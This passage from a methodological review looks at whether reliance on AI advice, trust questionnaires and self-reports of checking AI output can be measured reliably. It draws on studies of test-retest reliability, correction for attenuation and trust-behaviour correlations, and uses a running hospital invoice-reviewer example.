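A test too short to rank individuals can still compare groups well in an experiment. Suppose 100 reviewers see explanations with the AI's labels, another 100 do not, and each reviewer supplies 14 cases. On the assumptions above, the standard error of the difference between the two group averages is less than 0.03, so a difference of 0.10 would be easy to detect. For two individual reviewers, the standard error of the difference is 0.19, so the hospital can learn almost nothing from a gap of 0.10.

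Averaging is only part of the reason. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, point out that experimenters and testers want opposite things from a task. Testers often measure reliability with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

ICC = variance between people ÷ (variance between people + variance between sessions + error variance)

Differences between people raise this ratio, but they also make it harder to see the effect of a treatment in an experiment. If every reviewer had the same true RSR, the experiment with explanations would be more precise, but the RSR would be useless for choosing between reviewers. Tasks that became popular because nearly everyone responds to them in the same way may therefore be poor tests of individuals.

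Hedge and colleagues gave students seven well-known tasks twice, three weeks apart. One was the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that may spell a different colour. The conflict slows people down, and a large replication project found this effect in every attempt. But the amount of slowing had an ICC of only 0.60 in one sample and 0.66 in another, even with 720 trials per session. Another robust effect, that people recognise a large letter faster than the small letters it is made of, had an ICC of 0. The same students also filled in an impulsiveness questionnaire, whose scales had ICCs between 0.70 and 0.91.

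Many of the weak scores were differences between two conditions. This is a concern for d′, which is also a difference, between acceptance of right advice and acceptance of wrong advice. People who readily accept advice in general will score high on both. Subtracting one from the other removes this shared readiness, as intended, but keeps the noise of both. If the two parts vary equally, each has a reliability of 0.70 and they correlate at 0.50, the reliability of the difference is (0.70 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.40. So d′ may be among the hardest scores to measure reliably, even though it best isolates discrimination.

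*Clarifying the reliability paradox* argues that reliability matters for comparing groups, not only for ranking individuals as some researchers had concluded from the paradox, because noisy measurement shrinks the observed differences between groups. Some behavioural tests can still give reliable individual scores. In *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks*, researchers changed some of the classic tasks so that people had more reason to process the conflicting information, and two of the new versions gave reliable individual scores in fewer than 100 trials. A similar approach might work for tests of reliance, for example by choosing wrong labels that some reviewers catch and others miss.

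### Retests of advice-taking

Anchoring experiments offer a close comparison. People see an arbitrary number before they estimate a quantity, and their estimates drift towards it. *Testing the Reliability of Anchoring Susceptibility Scores* found this drift on 14 of 18 questions, even though participants were warned about it. But when the researchers tried four ways of scoring each person's susceptibility, reliability was very low for one score and negative for the other three.

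*Assimilation to External Cues*, by Rebholz, Röseler and Groß, reanalysed three published experiments with 344 participants in total and found high reliability for advice-taking but none for anchoring. The advice-taking score measures only how far people move towards an adviser's number, and a person could move equally far towards good and bad advice. The finding therefore supports the idea that people differ consistently in acceptance bias, but leaves open whether they differ consistently in discrimination.

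The most detailed retest, reported by Karvelis, Hauke and colleagues (2024) in *Test-retest reliability of behavioral and computational measures of advice taking under volatility*, used a human adviser. In each of 153 trials, participants predicted which of two colours would win a lottery. A pie chart showed the true odds, and a prerecorded video showed the adviser recommending one colour. The adviser knew more than the participants but sometimes had reasons to mislead them. The advice was consistently helpful at first, but later the adviser's intentions changed quickly. Thirty-nine healthy adults did the task twice, two weeks apart.

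Accuracy had an ICC of 0.61, and the tendency to keep trusting or distrusting the adviser after a win had an ICC of 0.52. All the other behavioural scores were below 0.5, including how often people followed the advice. Even the accuracy result is weak evidence of stable reliance, because Karvelis and colleagues counted a choice as accurate if it had the better odds. The pie chart displayed those odds, so a participant could have scored perfectly without looking at the adviser.

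Measurement noise explains only part of the low agreement. Karvelis and colleagues fitted a computational model to each person's choices, then simulated people who followed the model exactly and never changed. They could recover the weight each simulated person gave to the adviser relative to the pie chart with an ICC above 0.7, but the ICC for real people tested twice was below 0.5. Participants also followed more advice in the second session, without becoming more accurate, but this average shift explained only about 0.03 of the shortfall. The researchers suspect that passing states such as mood, motivation and energy contributed, but they did not measure them. They also note that people may have feared a trick in the first session and relaxed by the second, so they suggest comparing a second session with a third.

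Thirty-nine people are too few to show how reliable the score is, because an ICC of 0.61 in a sample of that size is compatible with a true value from about 0.4 to 0.8. Williams, FitzGibbon and colleagues (2025), in *Sample size matters when estimating test–retest reliability of behaviour*, retested 150 people on a task in which the better of two symbols kept changing, then used simulations to estimate how many participants such studies need. For a typical behavioural score, a study needed 167 people to estimate the share of variance that lies between people to within 0.05, with 80 percent confidence. Their own task gave reliable scores, so decisions made under uncertainty can be consistent enough to measure.

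No published study appears to have done the same for appropriate reliance on AI. RAIR, RSR and d′ seem to have no retests across days, tasks or AI models, and no split-half coefficients. Yet such scores are in common use. Raees and Papangelis counted 13 studies that measured over-reliance and 8 that measured under-reliance. *Enhancing Human-AI Collaboration* (Introzzi, 2025) found that people fall into clusters in how they perform with and rely on AI advisers, but only a retest could show whether they stay in the same cluster.

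A retest need not be large. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) retested 92 people on a 13-item questionnaire after one week and 122 people after two weeks. A behavioural retest would also need new cases of equal difficulty, which is more work but still feasible.

### What noise does to a correlation

An unreliable behavioural score also makes questionnaires look worse than they are. Suppose that a trust scale with a reliability of 0.95 correlates at 0.37 with a behavioural reliance score. Random error in either measure weakens the correlation between them, and a formula that Charles Spearman proposed in 1904, the correction for attenuation, estimates what the correlation would be without it:

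corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

If the behavioural score has a reliability of 0.50, the corrected correlation is 0.37 ÷ √(0.95 × 0.50), or about 0.54. With these reliabilities, even a perfect relationship between the two underlying properties would produce an observed correlation of only 0.69. A researcher who finds 0.37 therefore can't conclude that the questionnaire has failed, since much of the shortfall may be due to the behavioural score's unreliability.

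But the 0.50 is an assumption, and the corrected correlation depends heavily on it. A reliability of 0.80 would give a corrected correlation of 0.42, and a reliability of 0.30 would give 0.69. A reliability below about 0.14 would give a correlation above 1, which is impossible. No one has yet measured the reliability of the behavioural score, so its critics and defenders can each assume a value that supports their position.

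Hedge and colleagues show how much the correction can change a conclusion. The correlation between two of their measures of people's ability to hold back a response rose from 0.52 to 0.90 after correction. The correlation between two others, the slowing in the Stroop task and in a similar task with arrows, rose only from 0.14 to 0.25. Hedge and colleagues warn that corrected values are themselves estimates and use them only as illustrations. The formula also assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If a bad mood makes some participants both rate the AI poorly and reject its advice, it inflates the observed correlation, and the correction inflates it further.

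The corrected correlation describes how trust and reliance would be related if someone could measure both without error. It doesn't help the hospital decide about Ana, because the hospital has only her actual scores. Suppose the average RSR among reviewers is 0.70 and the reliability is 0.50. The best estimate of Ana's true RSR is then 0.60, halfway between her score of 0.50 and the average. The 95 percent range is roughly 0.41 to 0.79, so she could be well below average or somewhat above it. If the hospital compared random pairs of candidates on this test, the one with the higher score would truly be better in about 75 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. A reliability of 0.90 would raise the 75 percent to about 90 percent.

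### When a changed score is not an error

People can also get different scores because they have changed how they use the AI, sometimes for good reason. Suppose Ana notices halfway through the test that the AI misreads invoices from one foreign supplier. Her later answers improve, so her scores on the two halves differ even though both measure her behaviour accurately. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* allowed for such learning by leaving out the first third of each block of trials, after which participants' use of advice tended to settle.

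Pronk, Molenaar and colleagues (2021), in *Methods to split cognitive task data for estimating split-half reliability*, therefore advise against comparing the first half of a test with the second. Putting odd-numbered trials in one half and even-numbered trials in the other balances learning and fatigue, but a single split can still give an unusual result by chance. They prefer to split the trials at random thousands of times and average the results. For the RSR, it would also make sense to divide the 14 relevant invoices evenly, since otherwise one half might contain 10 and the other 4. These methods estimate how consistently a test measures a person's average behaviour during one sitting. They can't show whether Ana's behaviour at the start of the next sitting will match her behaviour at the end of this one.

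Experience from earlier studies can affect results too. In *Some People Heed Advice Less than Others*, Schultze, Gerlach and Rittich (2017) asked 191 students to estimate 100 distances between cities with help from an adviser. Students who described themselves as more assertive and competent took slightly less advice, with a correlation of −0.16. When the researchers left out 86 students who had taken part in similar studies, the correlation strengthened to −0.29. The difference may be chance, but familiarity with such tests may also change what they measure, which would be a problem for any certificate that people have to renew.

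A new AI should change people's behaviour even more. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* combined 129 data sets and found that information about the adviser's likely quality was the strongest predictor of how much advice people took. Age and gender did not predict it. If the hospital installs a better AI between two tests, a sensible reviewer will accept more of its labels the second time. An ICC that counts changes in the average will then fall, even if all reviewers shift by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. If only some reviewers notice the improvement, the ranking changes as well.

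To separate such changes from noise, researchers could test the same people on fresh cases with the same AI, and again with a different one. Suppose scores correlate at 0.80 when the AI stays the same and at 0.40 when it changes. Correcting for a reliability of 0.80 on each occasion gives a correlation of 0.40 ÷ 0.80, or 0.50. Many reviewers who handled the old AI well would handle the new one badly, and a longer test would not fix that.

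## Do trust questionnaires predict who relies on AI?

Several studies have compared trust scores with behaviour, and most found a weak link. A trust questionnaire takes a few minutes and often has an alpha above 0.90, whereas scoring one reviewer's reliance precisely could take hundreds of invoices. If trust scores predicted how reviewers treat an AI's labels, the hospital could avoid a lot of testing.

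### What the scales ask

The most widely used questionnaire is the Trust in Automation Scale, which Jian and colleagues published in 2000. They drew its 12 items from groups of words that people connect with trust in machines. Respondents rate statements such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am confident in the system" from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Researchers who study AI often replace "the system" with "the AI".

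Jian and colleagues regarded trust and distrust as opposite ends of one dimension. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) tested this idea with 1,485 people in *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures*. Each person watched one video of a chatbot and one of an automated car. One system performed well and the other badly; the bad chatbot, for example, answered that the sky is brown. A one-dimensional model fitted the ratings poorly, with an RMSEA (a measure of misfit that should be below about 0.06) of 0.157. The item "I am wary of the AI" was related to both trust and distrust, and "I am familiar with the AI" had little in common with the other items. Dropping these two items and separating trust from distrust improved the fit, but the RMSEA was still 0.110. The alphas were 0.96 for trust and 0.86 for distrust.

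A newer eight-item scale by Hoffman and colleagues did better in the same study. One dimension was enough to describe it, and its alpha was 0.95. But its scores correlated at 0.93 with the trust items of the older scale, so it seems to measure almost the same thing as those items.

McGrath and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, also found two dimensions in the 12-item scale. They caution that the split may be an artefact of the wording, since the distrust items are the negatively worded ones. They developed a three-item form for studies that measure trust repeatedly, covering how confident people are in the AI, how reliable they find it and how far they can trust it. Its alpha was 0.97, which is unsurprising because the three statements are so close in meaning.

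Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust in AI-Generated Health Advice (TAIGHA) Scale and Short Version (TAIGHA-S)*, wanted a scale specifically for AI-generated health advice. They also objected that older items mostly describe the system, whereas trust is an attitude of the person using it. They had a language model write 60 items, removed more than half automatically and kept the 10 that expert raters judged most relevant. Five measure trust, such as "I feel comfortable about following the AI's health advice", and five distrust, such as "I think following the AI's advice could pose health risks."

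In a test with 385 people in the UK, TAIGHA had an alpha of 0.95 and its four-item short form had an alpha of 0.88. A model with separate dimensions for trust and distrust fitted well. The correlation between the two dimensions was −0.84, so people who scored high on one tended to score low on the other, although Kopka and colleagues describe them as orthogonal, which would mean that they are unrelated.

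### Intentions and actions

McGrath and colleagues tested the 12-item scale on written scenarios. In their first study, 270 people read about a self-driving car, a medical app or a virtual assistant that recommends phone plans. The system performed either well or badly, and participants rated their trust in it and then their intention to use it. A second study with another 270 people varied the system's integrity instead. Trust scores, together with background variables and the version of the scenario, explained more than 70 percent of the variance in intentions for every system. In the second study, the background variables and scenario version alone explained between 30 and 55 percent. The three-item form also predicted intentions in two further studies with about 180 people each.

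However, nobody in these studies relied on an AI. Participants rated both their trust and their intentions within minutes of each other, after reading the same short text, and "I can trust the AI assistant" means nearly the same as "I would follow the system's recommendation." Part of the 70 percent also reflects differences between the scenarios more than differences between people, since most readers will both trust a competent system more and be more willing to use it. McGrath and colleagues chose the three items partly because they correlated with intentions, though they then tested the short form on new participants. They acknowledge that people do not always act as they intend, and they call for tests against behaviour.

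Kopka and colleagues ran such a test. Each participant read a description of a patient's symptoms and chose between emergency care, non-emergency care and self-care. They then read an AI's advice, chose again and filled in the questionnaires. The researchers counted only people whose first choice differed from the advice, and recorded whether they switched to it:

| Questionnaire | Correlation with following the advice | 95 percent interval | Variance explained |
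|---|---|---|---|
| TAIGHA, trust items | 0.37 | 0.22 to 0.50 | 14% |
| TAIGHA, distrust items | −0.19 | −0.34 to −0.03 | 4% |
| Trust in Automation Scale | 0.26 | 0.10 to 0.40 | 7% |
| General propensity to trust technology | 0.09 | −0.07 to 0.24 | 1% |

If half of these people switched, the 0.37 would mean that roughly 65 percent of those with above-average trust did so, compared with 35 percent of the others. That is a real difference, but an employer who used the scale to guess whether each person would switch would be wrong about a third of the time.

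Correlations were higher when a questionnaire's wording was closer to the decision. General attitudes to technology predicted almost nothing, while questions about following this AI's health advice were the best predictors. But the widths of the intervals imply that only about 150 of the 385 participants had disagreed with the AI and could be counted. With so few people, the difference between correlations of 0.37 and 0.26 could be due to chance.

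The design may also have affected the correlations. Participants rated their trust after deciding whether to follow the advice, and those who had followed it may have said they felt comfortable doing so in order to seem consistent. This could have inflated the 0.37 correlation. Because the ratings came after the decision, the correlation also doesn't show that trust scores can predict later decisions. But each person made only one decision that counted, and a single yes-or-no choice is a very noisy measure of someone's usual behaviour, so the link between trust and typical reliance could be stronger than 0.37.

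### Three decades of automation studies

Older research on automation offers more data. In a doctoral dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, Patton (2023) reviewed studies that measured trust with a questionnaire and reliance through behaviour, either as agreement with the automation or as the choice to turn it on. (Patton and Christopher Wickens published the review as an article in 2024.) Patton searched Google Scholar, the journal *Human Factors* and the proceedings of a major conference in the field, and excluded studies that reported only how accurate people's decisions were.

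The weighted average correlation between trust and reliance was 0.15, so trust explained about 2 percent of the variance in reliance. If half of all people accepted a piece of advice, this correlation would mean that about 56 percent of the more trusting half accepted it, compared with about 44 percent of the less trusting half.

The individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, but both extremes come from very small samples. The 0.71 came from six people, so its 95 percent interval runs from about −0.24 to 0.97. The same study reported another correlation of −0.16, also based on six people. The −0.23 came from 18 people and is compatible with a moderately positive correlation.

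The pool has other weaknesses. Its 25 correlations come from only 10 studies, and several studies contributed more than one, apparently from the same participants. One study by Chien and colleagues carries about half of the total weight, and without it the weighted average would be about 0.10. Patton couldn't include many studies that had measured both trust and reliance because they didn't report enough statistics. One included study reported a significant correlation but left out a non-significant one, which may have pushed the average up slightly.

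The average is also a little uncertain. Patton's dissertation gives 0.15 in the results and 0.13 in the discussion, but averaging the correlations in its table gives about 0.165 with larger samples weighted more heavily and 0.145 with equal weights. None of these figures suggests a strong link. A more serious limitation is that the studies date from 1992 to 2022, so they can't show whether the link is equally weak for people who use today's chatbots.

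Patton's review also helps explain why many people expect a stronger link. In studies that varied the automation's accuracy, trust and reliance both tended to rise with accuracy, so a researcher who compares a good system with a bad one will see them move together. But the hospital wants to compare reviewers who all use the same system, and their differences in trust may poorly predict who relies on it most.

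One reason is that reliance also depends on how confident people are in their own ability. In Patton's own experiments, people used automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their confidence in doing the task alone. A reviewer with modest trust in the AI and very little confidence in her own judgement might accept more of its labels than a trusting colleague who is sure of his skills. Overloaded people may also rely on automation they distrust because they couldn't finish the work otherwise.

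### A higher correlation that doesn't add up

A recent fact-checking experiment seems to show a stronger link. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims, each with an AI's verdict on whether it was true. For each claim, participants could view the evidence behind the verdict and chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group saw explanations of the verdict, another saw explanations of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw neither. At the end, everyone filled in a ten-item trust questionnaire.

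Across all participants, trust correlated at 0.425 with how often they used the AI's verdict. But the paper also reports a negative correlation within each of the three groups, at −0.17 for the group that saw explanations of the verdict and −0.35 for each of the other two.

A correlation can be positive overall and negative in every group, but only if there are large differences between the groups. For example, if one group trusted the AI a great deal and nearly always used it, while another trusted it little and rarely used it, combining them would produce a positive correlation even if the more trusting people within each group used the AI less. Here the groups were nearly alike. Their average trust scores were 32.0, 33.4 and 33.9 on a scale from 10 to 50, and they used the AI's verdict on 54, 52 and 58 percent of claims.

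The paper's statistical tests imply that group membership accounted for at most about 1 percent of the variance in trust and 2 percent of the variance in use of the AI. The most that such differences could add to the overall correlation is

√(0.01 × 0.02) ≈ 0.01

The three negative correlations average −0.29, so the overall correlation should be about −0.28. It can't be 0.425, which means at least one set of figures is wrong or mislabelled.

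The positive figure is probably right, because it matches the regression in the same paper. The negative ones may belong to a different analysis. Warren and colleagues also found a correlation of −0.29 between trust and how often people used the underlying evidence, which is exactly the average of the three group figures. It would make sense for less trusting people to consult the evidence more, and one participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". But only the raw data could confirm this explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis by one of the experiment's researchers, reprints both sets of figures without correcting them.

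Sun renames what the questionnaire measured from "subjective trust" to "subjective reliance". This seems more accurate, since the items include "I would not hesitate to use the information the AI system supplied to me". Participants answered such items just after deciding eight times whether to use the AI, so the 0.425, even if correct, may partly reflect their memory of those decisions.

### Changes within one person

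All the correlations so far compare different people. Trust could still affect how much each person relies on the AI from moment to moment. Ana might accept most labels in the morning, notice a bad mistake by the AI at noon and override it more often in the afternoon. If all her colleagues reacted the same way, trust would strongly affect reliance, but a questionnaire given once might not predict who relied on the AI most.

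In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), 60 people answered science questions and 20 doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms, all with advice from a simulated AI. Each person worked through 30 problems, and after each one they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. If their first answer to the next problem differed from the AI's, the researchers recorded whether they switched.

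Higher trust went with more switching, with correlations from 0.80 to 0.95 across the three versions of the experiment. These can't be compared directly with TAIGHA's 0.37, because Srinivasan and Thomason grouped all decisions by trust rating, calculated how often people switched at each level, and correlated the trust levels with these switching rates. Averaging in this way removes most of the unpredictability of individual decisions.

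A made-up example shows how much difference this can make. Suppose people switch 30 percent of the time when their trust is 0, and 4 percentage points more often for each additional point of trust, reaching 70 percent at 10. The correlation between trust levels and switching rates is 1. But if all trust levels are equally common, the correlation between trust and individual decisions is only 0.25.

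The analysis also mixes changes within people with differences between them. If some participants always gave high ratings and often switched, while others always gave low ratings and rarely switched, the same pattern would appear even if nobody's behaviour changed. Researchers could separate the two by subtracting each person's average trust from their ratings and testing whether people switch more than usual when their trust is higher than usual. Without this analysis, the experiment is suggestive but doesn't establish how strongly trust and reliance move together within one person.

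Trust ratings may still be useful for deciding when to help someone. In a follow-up experiment, Srinivasan and Thomason had the AI explain its advice only when a person's trust rating had fallen below 5. In those moments, people rejected correct advice less often than participants who never saw explanations. Showing explanations all the time did not produce a similar improvement. Unlike choosing reviewers, this use does not require assuming that a rating reflects a lasting trait, because the AI responds to the person's latest rating.

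### How much people rely, and how well

None of the correlations that Kopka and colleagues report takes into account whether the AI was right, so even a perfect correlation between trust and accepting advice would not show that trusting people rely on AI well.

Trust seems to relate mainly to acceptance bias. In the experiment by Srinivasan and Thomason, people with high trust rejected correct advice less often but also accepted incorrect advice more often. The doctors accepted 26 percent of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 percent when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68 percent of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40 percent otherwise.

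In the earlier example, Ana switched to the AI's label in 71 percent of the disagreements where it was right and 50 percent of those where it was wrong. A warier colleague, Dana, might give the same first answers but switch in 50 and 29 percent of these cases. Both would have a d′ of 0.54, so they would be equally good at telling right labels from wrong ones. A trust questionnaire might correctly identify Ana as the one who accepts more labels, but the hospital still wouldn't know which of them to prefer.

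Which reviewer does better depends on how accurate the AI is. With the current system, which is right in 34 of the 48 disagreements, Ana gets 31 right and Dana about 27. With a worse system that was right in only 14, Dana would get 31 right and Ana about 27. A trust score could help in choosing between them only if the hospital already knew how accurate the AI was, and in that case it could simply tell both reviewers the AI's accuracy.

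### Does asking about trust change reliance?

Answering questions can influence what people do next, an effect psychologists call the question-behaviour effect. Someone who has just rated an AI as "deceptive" or "reliable" may look for its mistakes or try to act in line with the rating. McGrath and colleagues note that a 12-item questionnaire interrupts people's work with an AI and may influence it. If so, a hospital that asked reviewers about trust before a reliance test would change the behaviour it wanted to measure.

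*Questioning trust in AI research* (Schrills, Franke and colleagues, 2026) tested whether filling in a trust questionnaire changes how people rely on an AI. In the experiment, 149 people classified patterns of geometric shapes with an AI's recommendations. Some rated their trust before the first block of tasks and others before the second, on either a shorter or a longer scale. Neither the timing nor the length of the questionnaire detectably changed how often they agreed with the AI or how long they took. This is reassuring, but the experiment was too small to rule out a minor effect. If each half had about 75 people, it could reliably detect only differences of nearly half a standard deviation.

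Schrills and colleagues describe the correlations between trust scores and reliance in the same experiment as "notably low", which adds to the evidence that trust scores predict reliance poorly. Participants' reliance instead matched what the researchers had told them about the AI's accuracy. For the hospital, this suggests that telling reviewers in a sentence how often the AI is right could influence their behaviour more than their general attitude does.

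### What trust scales are for

Defenders of trust scales can reply that even a perfect measure of trust might correlate weakly with reliance, because trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. Scharowski and colleagues argue that, for this reason, researchers who observe only behaviour are not measuring trust at all. A correlation near 1 would even be suspicious, because it would suggest that the questionnaire was just another measure of reliance.

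The scales measure attitudes with some success. In the study by Scharowski and colleagues, average trust was 4.53 out of 7 for the chatbot that answered correctly and 1.78 for the one that made elementary mistakes. The scores could therefore help a developer learn how people feel about a new system.

Patton argues that trust also matters for the people who do the work. An operator who has to rely on a system she distrusts may be under more stress and watch it more closely, leaving less attention for other tasks. There is some evidence that distrust goes with closer watching. In two eye-tracking studies, trust had an average correlation of −0.31 with how much people looked at the automation, though one of the studies had only six participants. Two reviewers might accept the same labels with very different amounts of strain, and a reliance score would not show the difference.

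This defence is weaker when researchers present reliance as the outcome a scale should predict. McGrath and colleagues use the term "predictive validity" for a result based on intentions. Kopka and colleagues describe following the AI's advice as the outcome that TAIGHA "aims to predict". They also concede that TAIGHA's ability to predict behaviour is limited, and they advise researchers to measure behaviour alongside trust whenever they can.

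## Do people's reports of their own checking match what they do?

The hospital could ask Ana how often she checks the AI's labels instead of whether she trusts it. Several questionnaires ask directly about checking or reliance, which is closer than trust to the behaviour that matters. But there is little evidence that people's answers match what they do. In the most relevant test, questionnaire scores explained about 6 percent of the variance in how accurately people judged a chatbot's statements, and nobody observed whether people with high scores checked more.

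### What the questions ask

Gabriel Lau and colleagues developed the most thoroughly tested of these questionnaires, the Critical Thinking in AI Use Scale, in six studies with 1,341 people. In *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, they describe a lasting tendency to check AI output, to learn how AI models work and fail, and to reflect on the wider effects of using them. They adapted 90 statements from three older questionnaires on critical thinking and reduced them to 13, which respondents rate from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"):

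| Dimension | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | 5 | "I try to check whether AI content is reliable" |
| Motivation | 4 | "I try to understand why AI gives different answers" |
| Reflection | 4 | "I sometimes think about how using AI might affect the environment" |

The total score is the mean of the three dimension averages, so people with very different checking habits can get the same total. A total of 3 could come from someone who always checks AI output but never thinks about its effects on society (averages of 5, 3 and 1), or from someone who worries about those effects but never checks (1, 3 and 5).

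The hospital would care most about the verification items, but these cover different things. One is about the opinion that checking is important, and another is about whether the person tries to check. A third begins "I sometimes check other sources", and a person who always does so might hesitate to agree. None of the items covers whether the AI was right, so a reviewer who checked every label and then overrode many correct ones could still get the highest score.

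The scale's alpha was 0.88 in one sample and 0.92 in another. When young adults in Singapore took it twice, their scores correlated at 0.70 after one week and 0.65 after two. Lau and colleagues take this as evidence of a fairly stable trait, though two weeks is a short time to show that. Scores also correlated at 0.70 with an older questionnaire on critical thinking in general. This is less impressive because the researchers had adapted their items from that questionnaire and two others. For example, they turned "I usually check the credibility of the source of information" into "I tend to check the sources of AI-generated information".

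The scale did not predict performance on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. One puzzle is how many sheep a farmer has left if he starts with 15 and all but 8 die. Lau and colleagues gave 376 people four such puzzles and expected high scorers on the scale to do better. They did slightly worse, but the correlation was about −0.09 and could be due to chance.

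The researchers suggest that the puzzles mostly measure intelligence and skill with numbers, and that many participants had seen them before. They offered this explanation after seeing the result, and it is only partly convincing. The sheep puzzle needs careful reading more than arithmetic, and only 35 percent of participants solved the one about how much dirt is in a hole. But the puzzles have nothing to do with AI, so the result doesn't show that people misreported their checking.

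### Judging a chatbot's statements

For their last study, Lau and colleagues built a task closer to what the scale asks about. After filling in the scale, 191 people judged 12 statements from a chatbot, six true and six false. Half came with a link to a relevant web page, and for the rest the link was missing, broken or irrelevant. Participants marked each statement as correct, incorrect or unsure, and the chatbot did not reveal the answers. They then reported how many statements they had checked and how. Finally, they wrote for five minutes about the effects of AI, and both they and an AI model rated the depth of their writing.

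| Outcome | Who or what scored it | Change per point on the scale | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of checking (0 to 4) | Participant's own report | +0.28 | 2% |
| Number of checking methods (0 to 4) | Participant's own report | +0.15 | 3% |
| Accuracy, all statements | Ground truth | +6.9 percentage points | 6% |
| Accuracy, relevant link | Ground truth | +3.5 points (not significant) | 1% |
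| Accuracy, no relevant link | Ground truth | +10.3 points | 8% |
| Depth of writing (0 to 100) | Participant's own rating | +7.3 | 9% |
| Depth of writing (0 to 4) | AI model's rating | +0.21 | 3% |

Lau and colleagues write that high scorers "actually engaged in more verification behaviour", but their evidence is participants' own reports. Only the accuracy scores used ground truth. Verí praises the study for linking a questionnaire to observed judgements, which is fair for accuracy but not for checking.

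The correlation between the scale and accuracy was about 0.25. In about 58 percent of random pairs of participants, the one who scored higher on the scale would be the more accurate. Twelve statements give only a noisy measure of a person's accuracy, so the scale's correlation with people's usual accuracy could be stronger.

The correlation with reported checking was even lower, at about 0.15, although participants gave both reports in the same session of about 17 minutes. The researchers had told them they didn't need search engines or other AI tools, which may have discouraged the habits that the scale measures.

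It is also unclear why high scorers were more accurate. If they were more accurate only because they checked more, and everyone reported their checking correctly, the correlation between score and accuracy could be at most 0.15. The observed correlation was 0.25. The difference may be chance, but high scorers may also have known more about the topics. The researchers did not measure prior knowledge, but ten participants gave answers such as "my own memory" when asked how they had checked.

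Alternatively, high scorers may have been more willing to commit to an answer. The researchers counted "unsure" as wrong, whereas a pure guess would be right half the time. A gain of 6.9 percentage points is about 0.8 of a statement, so a participant could achieve it by guessing on fewer than two statements instead of marking them "unsure".

Some evidence counts against this explanation. For statements with a relevant link, each extra point on the scale went with 3.5 percentage points fewer "unsure" answers and 3.5 points more right ones, so the share of definite wrong answers hardly changed. Guessing would have added as many wrong answers as right ones. But neither difference was statistically significant, and the clearest gains came on the statements without a relevant link.

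### Patterns of reliance without right answers

Other questionnaires leave out accuracy on purpose. Hou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring undergraduate students' reliance on generative AI during problem-solving*, argue that open-ended problems often have no single right answer against which to score reliance. They asked students in Singapore how they had used AI in a task they had just finished, and found four patterns in the answers:

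- Reflective use means revising prompts, reading the responses critically and using AI to improve one's own drafts.
- Cautious use means looking out for errors and sometimes discarding what the AI produced.
- Thoughtless use means pasting the task into the AI, or pasting its output into the solution without major changes.
- Collaborative use means discussing the AI's output with other students and helping one another find mistakes.

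The researchers identified these patterns in 800 responses and confirmed them in 730 more from the same activity and 1,173 from a different one. The alpha for the whole scale was 0.84.

Thoughtless use differs from over-reliance. A student who pastes a correct answer without reading it has relied on the AI appropriately, at least by the case-by-case definition. Another student may read an answer critically and still accept a mistake. The scale could help a teacher who wants students to think for themselves, but it can't show whether they followed the AI when it was right.

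The patterns also depend on the task. Hou and colleagues found that students reported more reflective, thoughtless and collaborative use when they built a 3D maze than when they drafted a policy. Since reflective and thoughtless use were both higher for the maze, students may simply have used AI more for it. The researchers compared some answers with students' chat histories, which is stronger evidence than another questionnaire, but only for high-scoring groups, so the comparison can't show whether other students described their use accurately.

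### What people admit

Hossain and Nawmi (2026) surveyed 382 students at an American university and interviewed 14 of them for *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing*. Their 20-item GenAI Reliance Types Scale distinguishes four types of reliance. Strategic reliance means planning how to use AI and evaluating what it writes, instrumental reliance means handing over limited jobs such as rephrasing a sentence, and dialogic reliance means developing ideas in conversation with the AI. Dependent reliance comes closest to uncritical use and is measured by items such as "I rarely question the accuracy or reliability of suggestions".

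On a seven-point scale, students averaged 5.11 for critically evaluating AI output and 2.64 for dependent reliance. Only 17 of the 382 students scored higher on dependent reliance than on every other type. Either most of these students were careful, or many preferred to describe themselves that way.

The correlation between critical evaluation and dependent reliance was −0.09, which is too weak to support Hossain and Nawmi's view that the two are opposites. Opposites should have a strong negative correlation, because a student who always verifies facts "against authoritative sources" can hardly be one who rarely questions them. Differences in how much students use AI may have hidden a negative relationship, since students who never use it have reason to disagree with both kinds of statement. Some students may also have agreed with statements without much thought, as the researchers found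 unusually long runs of identical answers from 28 students.

The interviews give a more direct reason to doubt the questionnaire answers. Seven students said they used to hand most of their work to AI. One said, "I used to use AI to do almost all of my assignments", and explained that she stopped when she realised she wasn't learning. No interviewee described using AI uncritically now. Hossain and Nawmi suggest that students may have changed their habits, or may have given answers that made them look good. They warn that the questionnaire may therefore underestimate current dependent reliance.

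The setting could easily have encouraged such answers. Uncritical use of AI can lead to accusations of cheating, and the interviewers told students which type of reliance their survey answers had shown. But 14 interviews are weak evidence. If dependent students were as rare as the survey suggests, there would be about a 53 percent chance that a random group of 14 included none. Their absence is somewhat stronger evidence here because the researchers deliberately chose students with different types of reliance.

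People do admit to uncritical use in other settings. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), one person said, "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI." Another said they did not care about the AI's commands or outputs as long as the result worked. A third felt that people who didn't use AI would fall behind. People may admit such things more readily where speed is valued and nobody is looking for misconduct.

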